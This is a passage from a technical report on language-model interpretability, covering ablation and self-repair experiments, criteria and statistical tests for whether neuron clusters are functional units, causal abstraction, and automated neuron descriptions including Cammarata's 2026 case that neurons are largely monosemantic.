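Finally, averaging can hide a unit by diluting its effect, as already seen with loss on ordinary prose. If ablation lowers accuracy by 30 points on the 2% of tokens where the model uses a cluster and changes nothing elsewhere, average accuracy falls by only 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. Ablating another group of neurons could lower accuracy slightly on every token and give the same average, so distinguishing the two cases requires a breakdown by token.

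### Experiments on self-repair

Experiments on self-repair give some idea of how much compensation occurs in practice, although most of them ablate whole layers or attention heads, the parts of an attention block that each move information between tokens separately. These experiments compare a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any later part. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the component and let everything after it respond. The two should match if nothing later compensates.

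McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, made this comparison in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and resample-ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because an ablation might also break later steps. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less.

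In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that directly added 2.0 to the correct answer's logit would lower that logit by only about 0.6. Dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, couldn't explain the compensation because the model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues caution that a weak ablation effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant.

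A large direct effect doesn't prove that a component is important either. McGrath and colleagues describe two simple networks in which removing a component leaves the output unchanged. In one, a later part supplies the same signal when the component is removed. In the other, a later part always cancels the component's signal, so the component never affects the output. The component's direct effect is large in both networks, but it normally helps produce the answer only in the first.

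*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single attention heads instead of layers, and ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. In the main experiment, Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

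Many heads showed some self-repair, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, ablating a helpful head even improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete repair shouldn't often mislead researchers looking for important components, because components differ so much in importance that even a large reduction in their effects rarely changes which components stand out. This is a serious difficulty for the distributed reply, because restoring 70% of a loss makes an effect about three times smaller, which can't on its own explain why ablating a supposedly essential cluster changes almost nothing.

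Part of the repair they measured was a by-product of arithmetic. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so this division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and a head adds 0.5 of it. If ablation makes the remaining contributions 2% larger, the logit changes by

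0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

and 0.29 of the lost 0.5 seems to have been repaired. But the rescaling enlarges the competing token's logit too. If the correct token leads by 4.0 and the head affects only the correct token, the lead changes by 0.02 × 4 − 0.51 = −0.43, so the apparent repair is only 0.07. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and they treat the figure as a rough guide.

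MLP neurons also contributed to the repair. In Llama-7B, one neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer often made up for 10% of a head's direct effect. These neurons usually act against the correct token, but less so after the ablation. Which neurons contribute most also varies between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

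The best-documented backup is in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", with help from three attention heads that copy the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the lead of "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Earlier research had identified eight heads as backups. Removing those eight along with the original three did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the eleven individual effects.

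Gong and colleagues then tested whether they could find the backups without being told which heads they were. They scored every other head by how much the effect of ablating it grew once the three copying heads were removed. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time. When they instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore responded to the loss of the copying heads specifically, not to damage in general.

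Researchers don't always find a backup when they look for one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing a circuit that handles whether something is alive, then searching the rest of the model for a replacement. In all four models, the best replacement recovered almost none of what was lost. The researchers searched for compact circuits, so the function could still have been spread over a much larger set of connections.

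### Is the compensation a response to damage?

Two recent papers describe parts of a model that oppose each other even before any ablation, whereas "repair" suggests that one part changes its behaviour when another is missing.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Across about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families, meaning that each layer cancelled part of what the previous one had added. In Llama 3.1 8B, scaling up a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, roughly in proportion.

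This correction occurred only along some directions, where the next layer removed everything the previous layer had added. Along other directions, the next layer added more. A cluster that wrote only along the corrected directions would leave almost nothing in the residual stream two layers later, so ablating it could have little effect even if no other part of the model compensated. Patrawala and colleagues didn't see this correction in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

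Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair in general is the lifting of a constant opposition. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried much of the answer. They set these core neurons to a series of values, which they express as a dose:

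λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value assigned to the neuron, m is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes whatever distinguishes the two statements in its activation, and −1 gives it its value on the other statement.

Every ordinary ablation has a dose on this scale. The neuron in the earlier "keys" example had an activation of 3.0 on the plural prompt and −1.0 on the singular one, so m is 1.0 and Δ is −4.0. A hypothetical later neuron, a counterweight, adds −0.3 × λ to the lead of "are" over "is". It reduces the right answer's lead in the intact model, and reduces it less as the dose falls.

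| Method | Value put in | Dose | Fall in lead without the counterweight | Fall in lead with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Resample ablation | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −0.5 | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| Activation patching | −1.0 | −1 | 1.60 | 1.00 |

A researcher who saw only the last row would conclude that the model had repaired 0.6 logits of damage. Mean ablation would suggest 0.3 logits. In both cases, the counterweight follows the same rule as in the intact model.

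Ahmad and colleagues found this kind of straight-line relation in 68 of the 81 downstream neurons and other directions they tested. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 pushed the same way as the core. A backup that switched on only after enough damage would instead give a flat line followed by a rise. They fitted each line to three doses and used it to predict the results at two intermediate doses. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. They acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well. They studied only one task, and they had selected the directions because they write words related to truth and falsity.

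If they are right, some weak effects are less misleading than the Hydra results suggest. When a later part already opposes a cluster in the intact model, the cluster's net influence on the answer is small, and ablation measures it fairly. Ablation underestimates a cluster that is producing the answer if a dormant backup takes over when the cluster is ablated. Compensation also does not always make an effect weak. Replacing the core neurons' activations with those from the opposite statement reduced the models' margin for the right answer by 53% to 57%, even though all the opposing parts could still respond.

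The two accounts conflict over GPT-2's name-copying heads. Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that become important once the original heads are removed, whereas Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight-line rule and that all seven were counterweights. Joint ablation can't decide between them. Suppose a core adds c to the lead, where c is normally 1.0, and a later part adds 0.7 − 0.7c. The later part adds nothing in the intact model, so removing it alone has no effect. Removing the core lowers the lead by 0.3, and removing both lowers it by 1.0. A backup that switches on when the core is removed could produce the same results. Halving the core's contribution would distinguish the two. A later part that follows the straight line would add 0.35, while a backup that responds only to complete removal would add nothing.

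The method of ablation can matter even more in real models than in the table. Pochinkov and colleagues found that ablating the same half of Mistral 7B's attention neurons lowered accuracy by as little as 9 points when they replaced each neuron's activation with its most common value, and by as much as 42 points when they used activations from randomly generated text. The method can even change the sign of an effect. When Rushing and Nanda zero-ablated a late head in Pythia-160M that was adding to the correct token's logit, that logit rose on some tokens, purely because of the rescaling step. The best way to judge whether an effect is weak is therefore to compare it with the effects of ablating other groups of neurons in the same way.

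### How much evidence a weak effect provides

A real unit can have a weak effect, so a weak effect doesn't prove that a cluster is not a unit. It is still evidence against the cluster being a unit if real units have weak effects less often than arbitrary groups of neurons do.

Suppose that a weak effect has a probability of 0.6 for a real unit and 0.9 for an arbitrary group. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured either rate. Starting from even odds, the probability that the cluster is a unit after a weak result is

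0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 40%

The result is mild evidence against the cluster. A strong effect would have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, which would raise the figure to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. Anyone who would count a strong effect in favour of a cluster has to count a weak one at least slightly against it, because a weak effect rules out a strong one.

A weak causal effect is at best neutral evidence about whether a cluster is a real unit. It could favour the cluster only if real units had weak effects more often than arbitrary groups of neurons did. A handful of neurons picked at random from hundreds of thousands will almost never have much effect, so real units could hardly have weak effects more often than that. This holds even if, as McGrath and colleagues suggest, more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation.

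How far belief should move depends on the experiment:

| Experiment (illustrative numbers) | Chance of a weak effect if a unit | Chance if arbitrary | Belief after a weak effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy averaged over general text | 0.88 | 0.9 | 49% |
| Logit lead on text related to the job | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% |
| The same, with likely backups also ablated | 0.15 | 0.9 | 14% |

A weak result in the first experiment is almost uninformative, because dilution would hide most real units. It is more informative in the last experiment, where a real unit is unlikely to go undetected.

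Repeating a poor experiment doesn't improve it much. Five weak results of the second kind would lower belief from 50% to about 12% if they were independent. But if a backup compensates for the ablated cluster, it will probably do so all five times, and the repeats will add little evidence to the first result. Ablating the suspected backup as well would be more useful than repeating the test.

### When the distributed reply is testable

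The reply becomes unfalsifiable when its defenders treat a strong effect as proof of a unit and a weak effect as proof that the unit's work is distributed. No ablation could then count against any cluster, even one chosen at random. Gong and colleagues prove that in a network with a perfectly dormant backup, the backup can have the same activation, gradient and individual ablation effect as a part that does nothing. Measuring parts one at a time in the intact model could not distinguish the two, so someone can always claim that a backup exists.

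The reply is testable only if it specifies how the parts' effects combine. If the parts back each other up, ablating them together should do more damage than the sum of ablating them separately. If their effects add, the joint effect should equal that sum and keep growing as more parts are ablated. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports ablating learned features in threes in a model trained on cell data rather than language. Of 5,000 measured effects, the joint effect fell short of the sum in 4,703 and exceeded it in only 7. The paper calls this pattern redundancy, but it is the opposite of what backup predicts. It arises when removing one part already does most of the damage that removing all three would do.

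Researchers need to measure the joint effect of ablating the clusters on the logit scale, because twenty clusters whose effects simply add can look like backups for one another when effects are measured in probability. They also need a matched control, because removing enough of any network will break it. If they keep enlarging the ablated set until the behaviour fails, they learn nothing about the original cluster unless ablating an equally large control set does less damage.

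A weak effect is also easier to attribute to redundancy when a separate measurement of redundancy predicted it before the ablation. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks attention heads by whether they mostly duplicate information or combine it in ways that no head does alone. Perturbing the quarter of heads that combined the most information harmed performance much more than perturbing random heads or the most redundant ones.

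The other prediction is that ablation should do most of its damage where the cluster is active. Rushing and Nanda found that attention heads have large direct effects on only a small share of tokens, so they often restricted their measurements to the top 2% of tokens for each head. An average drop of 0.6 points from ablating a cluster might likewise be a 30-point drop on 2% of tokens. If the drop is about 0.6 points everywhere, dilution doesn't explain the weak effect. However, ablating even an arbitrary group of neurons will do most of its damage where the group is active, because zero ablation barely changes a neuron whose activation is already near zero. A convincing test therefore compares the damage on text that requires the cluster's supposed function, chosen before the ablation, with the damage on other text where the cluster is equally active.

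## Tests of whether a cluster is a functional unit

Suppose researchers have labelled a cluster of 40 neurons "legal text" because the neurons are active on contracts and court rulings. Ablating the cluster lowers the model's next-token accuracy by 2 percentage points on legal text and by 0.1 percentage points on other text. We still can't tell from these results whether the cluster is a functional unit, partly because it isn't obvious what counts as one. Philosophers of science and neuroscientists have faced the same problem with parts of the brain.

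### What counts as a functional unit

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a criterion called mutual manipulability for deciding which parts of a system belong to the mechanism behind an activity. As Baumgartner and Casini (2025) state it, a part belongs if intervening on the activity changes the part and intervening on the part changes the activity. The legal-text cluster seems to meet this criterion, because giving the model a contract activates the cluster's neurons, and ablating them makes the model worse at contracts.

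The first half of the criterion is weaker than it looks, because nobody can change a whole activity without also directly changing some of its parts. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed, and Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, uses the notion to explain how a whole relates to its parts. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* argues that fat-handed interventions leave open which parts belong to the mechanism unless researchers add further restrictions. For example, a contract also activates neurons that respond to long words or numbered lists, whether or not those neurons help predict legal text. The second half of the criterion wrongly rules out any part that has a perfect backup.

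Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, refined the criterion in response to critics. They argue that a part is relevant because it lies causally between the start and the end of the activity. In a language model, this means the text changes the cluster's activations and those changes alter the output. Neurons that respond to long words but don't affect the output no longer qualify. However, a part that supports everything the model does, such as a rescaling step, still qualifies.

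Specificity helps exclude parts of that kind. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, connects the term with two ideas. In the first sense, which this report uses elsewhere, a specific cause ideally has a single effect. In the second, based on David Lewis's notion of influence, a cause is specific if many different settings of it produce many different effects, as with a volume dial but not an on/off switch. A cluster could be specific in the first sense but not the second. Whether a cluster appears specific also depends on which effects researchers check. One that looks dedicated to legal text may be just as important for medical papers that nobody tested.

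Woodward also discusses stability, which is whether a causal relationship holds when conditions change, and proportionality, which is whether the description of the cause leaves out irrelevant detail. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that standards like these don't reliably select the right level of description and can favour explanations so general that they are almost empty. So these standards may not settle whether the functional unit is 40 neurons, 4,000 neurons or the whole layer.

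Neuroscientists use double dissociation to separate functions. If one brain injury impairs speech but spares face recognition, speech might just be the harder task and fail first after any damage. A second injury that impairs face recognition but spares speech rules out that explanation. The equivalent for the legal-text cluster would be a second cluster whose removal harms the model's performance on, say, recipes but not on contracts.

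A double dissociation still doesn't prove that there are two functional units. Suppose that ten neurons contribute to two jobs. Neuron 1 contributes 1 point to job A and 10 to job B, neuron 2 contributes 2 and 9, and so on up to neuron 10, which contributes 10 and 1. Removing neurons 9 and 10 reduces job A's total by 35% and job B's by only 5%, and removing neurons 1 and 2 does the reverse. This is a double dissociation, yet the neurons form a gradual series with no boundary. Selective damage can also fail to reveal a function, as when removing one transistor from a simulated microprocessor stops one video game but not others.

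Under a workable definition, a cluster is a functional unit if it carries some of the text's causal effect on the output, contributes much more to one describable job than to others, and would do that job less well if its members were replaced with similar neurons.

### Six tests and the errors they prevent

**Damage beyond matched controls.** Researchers ablate the cluster, then ablate n matched control groups in the same way, and count the number k that do at least as much damage. The chance of the cluster ranking this high if it were just another control is

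p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

If researchers ablate 99 control groups of 40 similar neurons and none does as much damage as the cluster, p is 0.01. The comparison guards against crediting the cluster with damage that ablating any 40 similar neurons would cause. The controls need to be about as active as the cluster on legal text, because zeroing neurons that are inactive on contracts does nothing and would make the test too easy to pass. If researchers picked the cluster from 500 candidates because its ablation did the most damage, each control should also be the most damaging of 500 groups.

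**Specificity.** Let D(job) be the damage to the cluster's supposed job and D(other) the damage to other jobs. Researchers can compare them in two ways:

ratio = D(job) / D(other)

difference = D(job) − D(other)

| Cluster (invented figures) | Damage on legal text | Damage elsewhere | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The legal-text cluster | 2.0 | 0.1 | 20 | 1.9 |
| A cluster that everything depends on | 20.0 | 18.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
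| A cluster with almost no effect | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.019 |

A paper should report both the ratio and the difference, because the ratio helps detect general damage and the difference helps detect effects too small to matter. The ratio is very sensitive to noise when its denominator is small. If the target damage is 2 points and the true damage elsewhere is between 0.02 and 0.18 points, the ratio could be between 11 and 100, while the difference stays between 1.82 and 1.98 points.

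**Sufficiency.** Ablation tests whether the model needs a cluster, but a model may need parts that merely allow other parts to do the job. To test whether the cluster does the job itself, researchers can keep it and ablate all other neurons in the same layers:

share recovered = (score with only the cluster − score with neither) / (intact score − score with neither)

If accuracy on legal text is 60% in the intact model, 20% when researchers ablate a set of neurons that includes the cluster, and 30% when they keep only the cluster from that set, the cluster recovers a quarter of the lost accuracy. This test is hard for a cluster of 40 neurons to pass because they may depend on the ablated neurons. In a less disruptive test, researchers copy the cluster's activations on a contract into a run on a recipe and check whether legal words become more likely. The copied values should be ones that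 the neurons take on real text, because setting the neurons to ten times their usual values might produce legal words by a route that the model never normally uses.

A minimality test checks whether a cluster contains neurons that contribute nothing. Researchers need to remove neurons both individually and in combination to find the smallest subset that still performs the cluster's function. Removing only one at a time fails for redundant clusters, such as the six "an" neurons, because performance may not fall even when the removed neuron contributes.

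A cluster's label may fit only the texts that suggested it, so researchers can test it on new ones. They write down the cluster's supposed job, choose new texts and predict whether ablation will harm the model's performance on each. For the legal-text cluster, the texts might include contracts from another country, a courtroom scene in a novel and a medical paper full of long words. The score is the share of texts with harmed performance that the researchers predicted correctly, minus the share of unaffected texts for which they wrongly predicted harm.

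**Stability.** To check that a group isn't a product of one search's text or settings, researchers can repeat the search and measure how far the two results overlap:

overlap = neurons in both groups / neurons in either group

Two groups of 40 neurons that share 30 have 50 distinct neurons between them, so their overlap is 30/50, or 0.6. Two random groups of 40 from Llama-3.1-8B would share only about 0.003 neurons on average. Neuron numbers don't correspond across separately trained models, so researchers have to compare what the clusters respond to and what they do. Failing to find the cluster in a second model is weaker evidence against it than failing to find it again in the first, because another training run might distribute the same work differently across neurons.

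### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned similar requirements into formal tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). They tested circuits made of connections between attention heads and MLP layers, but the same logic applies to groups of neurons.

| Test | What a circuit must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit alone scores higher than the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs |
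| Independence | Once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores are statistically independent of the full model's |
| Minimality | No connection matters as little as the random connections that the researchers add for comparison |
| Sufficiency | The circuit alone matches the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of random circuits do |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing at least 90% of random circuits |

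For minimality, they measured how much removing a connection e from a circuit C changes its score s, averaged over inputs x with correct answers y:

δ(e, C) = average of |s(C(x), y) − s(C without e(x), y)|

They then added random paths to the circuit, removed connections from those paths, and used the resulting changes as the baseline for the effect of removing an irrelevant connection.

Two circuits that programmers had deliberately built into small transformers passed the tests of equivalence, independence and minimality. None of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models passed all three. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The name-copying circuit in GPT-2 Small and a circuit for choosing a later year failed all three. About half of the connections in the year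 circuit were dispensable. The name-copying and year circuits still reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary, even though their boundaries are wrong.

The equivalence test counts only how often the circuit outperforms the model, so a circuit that scores 0.01 higher on half the inputs and 5 lower on the other half would pass. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data show a violation, so passing is easier with a small data set. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the tests miss real violations.

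Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues found that removing the name-copying or year circuit with activation patching did more damage than removing all of the model's connections. This did not happen with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it, and the same caution applies to ablation in general.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

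None of these tests shows what a cluster computes. To investigate that, researchers can propose an algorithm with named variables and check whether changing a cluster has the same effect as changing the variable it supposedly represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give an example, simplified here, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The input is two pairs of symbols, each 0 or 1. The answer is "yes" if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise.

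The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, and B₂ is the same for the second pair. The answer is "yes" when B₁ = B₂. The network has four hidden neurons:

N₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), N₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), N₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), N₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

It answers "yes" when N₁ + N₂ equals N₃ + N₄. The hypothesis is that the cluster {N₁, N₂} represents B₁ and that {N₃, N₄} represents B₂. An interchange intervention tests it in four steps:

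1. Choose a base input, here (1, 1, 0, 1). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and the answer is "no". The neurons are (0, 0, 0, 1).
2. Choose a source input, here (0, 1, 1, 1). Its first pair doesn't match, so B₁ = 0. The neurons are (0, 1, 0, 0).
3. Run the algorithm on the base input but with B₁ taken from the source. Now B₁ and B₂ are both 0, so the answer becomes "yes".
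4. Run the network on the base input but with N₁ and N₂ taken from the source. The neurons become (0, 1, 0, 1), the two sums are equal, and the network also answers "yes".

The algorithm and the network agree on the swap above. The share of swaps on which they agree, taken over many pairs of inputs, is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness. For {N₁, N₂}, it is 100% over all 256 combinations of base and source. If researchers had proposed N₁ alone as B₁, the same swap would have left the neurons at (0, 0, 0, 1) and the answer at "no". The network still agrees with the algorithm on 66% of swaps when only N₁ is swapped, so a score well above half doesn't mean the cluster is complete.

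Ablation separates the right cluster from a wrong one less clearly. Zeroing {N₁, N₂} lowers the network's accuracy from 100% to 50%, while zeroing {N₁, N₃}, which represents neither variable, lowers it to 62.5%. Both pairs look important, and the drops in accuracy don't show what the neurons represent.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on its variables always have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) places ablation, activation patching and several other methods within this theory. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that matching effects alone don't show where the network represents a variable. A constructive abstraction also specifies the location by assigning each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups.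 Someone who proposes a cluster is making a claim of this kind.

That requirement may be too strict for trained networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers who trained a network on a version of the matching task couldn't find separate groups of neurons for the variables. They found the variables only after rotating the hidden layer, so each variable corresponded to a direction across many neurons. This result comes from a single small network, but it shows that a model can implement an understandable algorithm without a neuron cluster for each step.

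### When a flexible map makes any algorithm fit

Rotation is one example of an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations before researchers swap parts of them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer's activations identify the input and can be set to produce any output. An unrestricted map can then carry out the algorithm in place of the network by identifying the input, computing the algorithm's answer after the swap and choosing activations that produce that answer.

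Sutter and colleagues found this problem in practice when they trained nonlinear maps on Pythia language models, using prompts like the earlier one about Mary and John. Interchange accuracy reached 100% even on models with random, untrained weights. These models can't do the task, so a perfect score with a flexible map doesn't show that a network has learned it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. They agree that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do with new inputs. Sutter and colleagues provide some support for this reply, since they found low interchange accuracy when they tested a map on names that had not appeared in its training data. Geiger, Harding and Icard also say that the required maps were strikingly hard to learn, but this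 is true of only one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on the matching task. The maps for the other two were almost perfect.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. These agreed with the Pythia model's actual performance during training much better than nonlinear maps did. However, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can create false results. Its example is an imagined model with an added neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no effect on anything. A linear map can combine this neuron with a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

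In an invented example, the gender neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the number direction is negative for singular and positive for plural. A sentence about a man has the values (−3, −1), and one about a woman has (3, −1). The map converts each pair into its sum and difference. Copying only the sum from the woman's sentence into the man's gives a sum of 2 and leaves the difference at −2, which corresponds to (0, 2). The number value is now positive, so the model predicts "are", as if gender controlled the verb. *Parasite Features* reports effects of this kind in trained models, on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

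Swapping the two original values instead of their sum would give (3, −1), and the verb would stay singular. Researchers who test a cluster of neurons directly, without a trained map, therefore avoid this error, but they still need to measure interchange accuracy on inputs not used in the search.

### Two clusters with the same effect

The figures for the legal-text cluster show that ablating it affects the output, and that the effect is larger on legal text than the average effect on the other texts the researchers tried. The other tests remain unresolved. An interchange intervention isn't possible yet, because "legal text" is a topic, not a variable in an algorithm. That test would need a more exact claim, such as that the cluster records whether a contract has already defined a term.

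Two different clusters could produce the same figures. Cluster A responds to contract language and makes legal terms more likely. Cluster B is an arbitrary 40 of 800 neurons that respond to formal writing of any kind. Suppose that formal writing, such as medical papers, makes up 5% of the non-legal text, and that ablating cluster B causes a loss of 2 points on all formal writing and none elsewhere. The average loss on non-legal text is then 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 points, the same as for cluster A.

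| Measurement (invented results) | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on legal text | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Accuracy lost on other text, on average | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Loss on legal text from ablating matched controls | 0 to 0.4 points | 1.6 to 2.5 points |
| Loss on medical papers | 0.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Effect of copying its activations on a contract into a recipe | Legal terms become more likely | Formal words of all kinds become more likely |
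| Members that a search on new text finds again | 34 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

Cluster A is a good candidate for a functional unit, although these results don't show whether all 40 neurons are necessary. Cluster B is a fragment of a larger group, and its label is wrong. A larger effect wouldn't have helped distinguish them, since a 10-point drop is unremarkable if matched controls also cause a 10-point drop. A cluster that causes a drop of only 0.2 points could still be a unit if its controls cause a drop of 0.01 and its label correctly predicts where the damage occurs.

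## Evidence from reading individual neurons

Researchers usually get labels like "legal text" in the last example by reading the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and looking for what they have in common. If most neurons had one clear meaning, clusters would be easier to find, because the search could start from parts that researchers already understood. For years, most researchers believed that few neurons were that clear. In October 2026, a widely read essay estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in one modern language model have a single main function. The reliability of that estimate depends on how researchers write and check the labels.

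### How a neuron gets a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, automated the reading. They collected passages that strongly activated a neuron, showed them to GPT-4 with the activation on each token, and asked for a short explanation. A model then received only the explanation and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predicted ones s, where ā and s̄ are their averages:

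score = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means that they don't track it at all. Suppose, with invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 10, that the explanation is "boats":

| | the | ferry | left | port | at | noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

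The score on this passage is 0.96. Adding the passage "her canoe hit a small rock" lowers the score over all twelve tokens to 0.71, because the model predicts 8 for "canoe" while the neuron stays at zero throughout. The neuron responds to ferry travel, not to boats in general, and the first passage alone could not have revealed the mistake.

Bills and colleagues applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Only 1.7% had an explanation that scored above 0.7 on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages. The score is a correlation, and 0.7 accounts for about half of the variation in a neuron's activations, so even these explanations left much of it unexplained. A human rater did no better on the one-layer model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, meaning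 that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

Better tools soon made neuron descriptions easier to produce. In 2024 the research lab Transluce published automatic descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. But these tools produce a description even for a neuron with no single meaning, so having a description for every neuron isn't evidence that the neurons are interpretable.

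### The case that neurons are already clean

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the AI startup Goodfire, has since changed his mind about neurons. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, he argued that researchers had misread the evidence for tangled networks. He presents the essay as informal and its argument as a working hypothesis.

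The best-known example of a polysemantic neuron comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. The neuron responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info, in *what are polysemantic neurons*, gives the older interpretation that cats and cars share no underlying feature and the neuron just ended up with both. Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape. According to the Hindustan Times, in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases support the new interpretation because they go beyond the images that first suggested it, though cats' legs fit it less obviously. HeadTopics, in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects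 cats and cars, with the V as their common feature.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version, which had the same size and training data. He trained further versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had several for particular kinds of car. Superposition instead predicts that a network short of neurons will put unrelated features together. This is good evidence against superposition in this network if the interpretations are right, but they come from someone looking for a common theme.

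The essay also withdraws an example that helped introduce the idea of superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. Losing the example weakens the case for superposition in real networks, though toy models still show that superposition can occur.

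For language models, the main evidence is Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, looking only at strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

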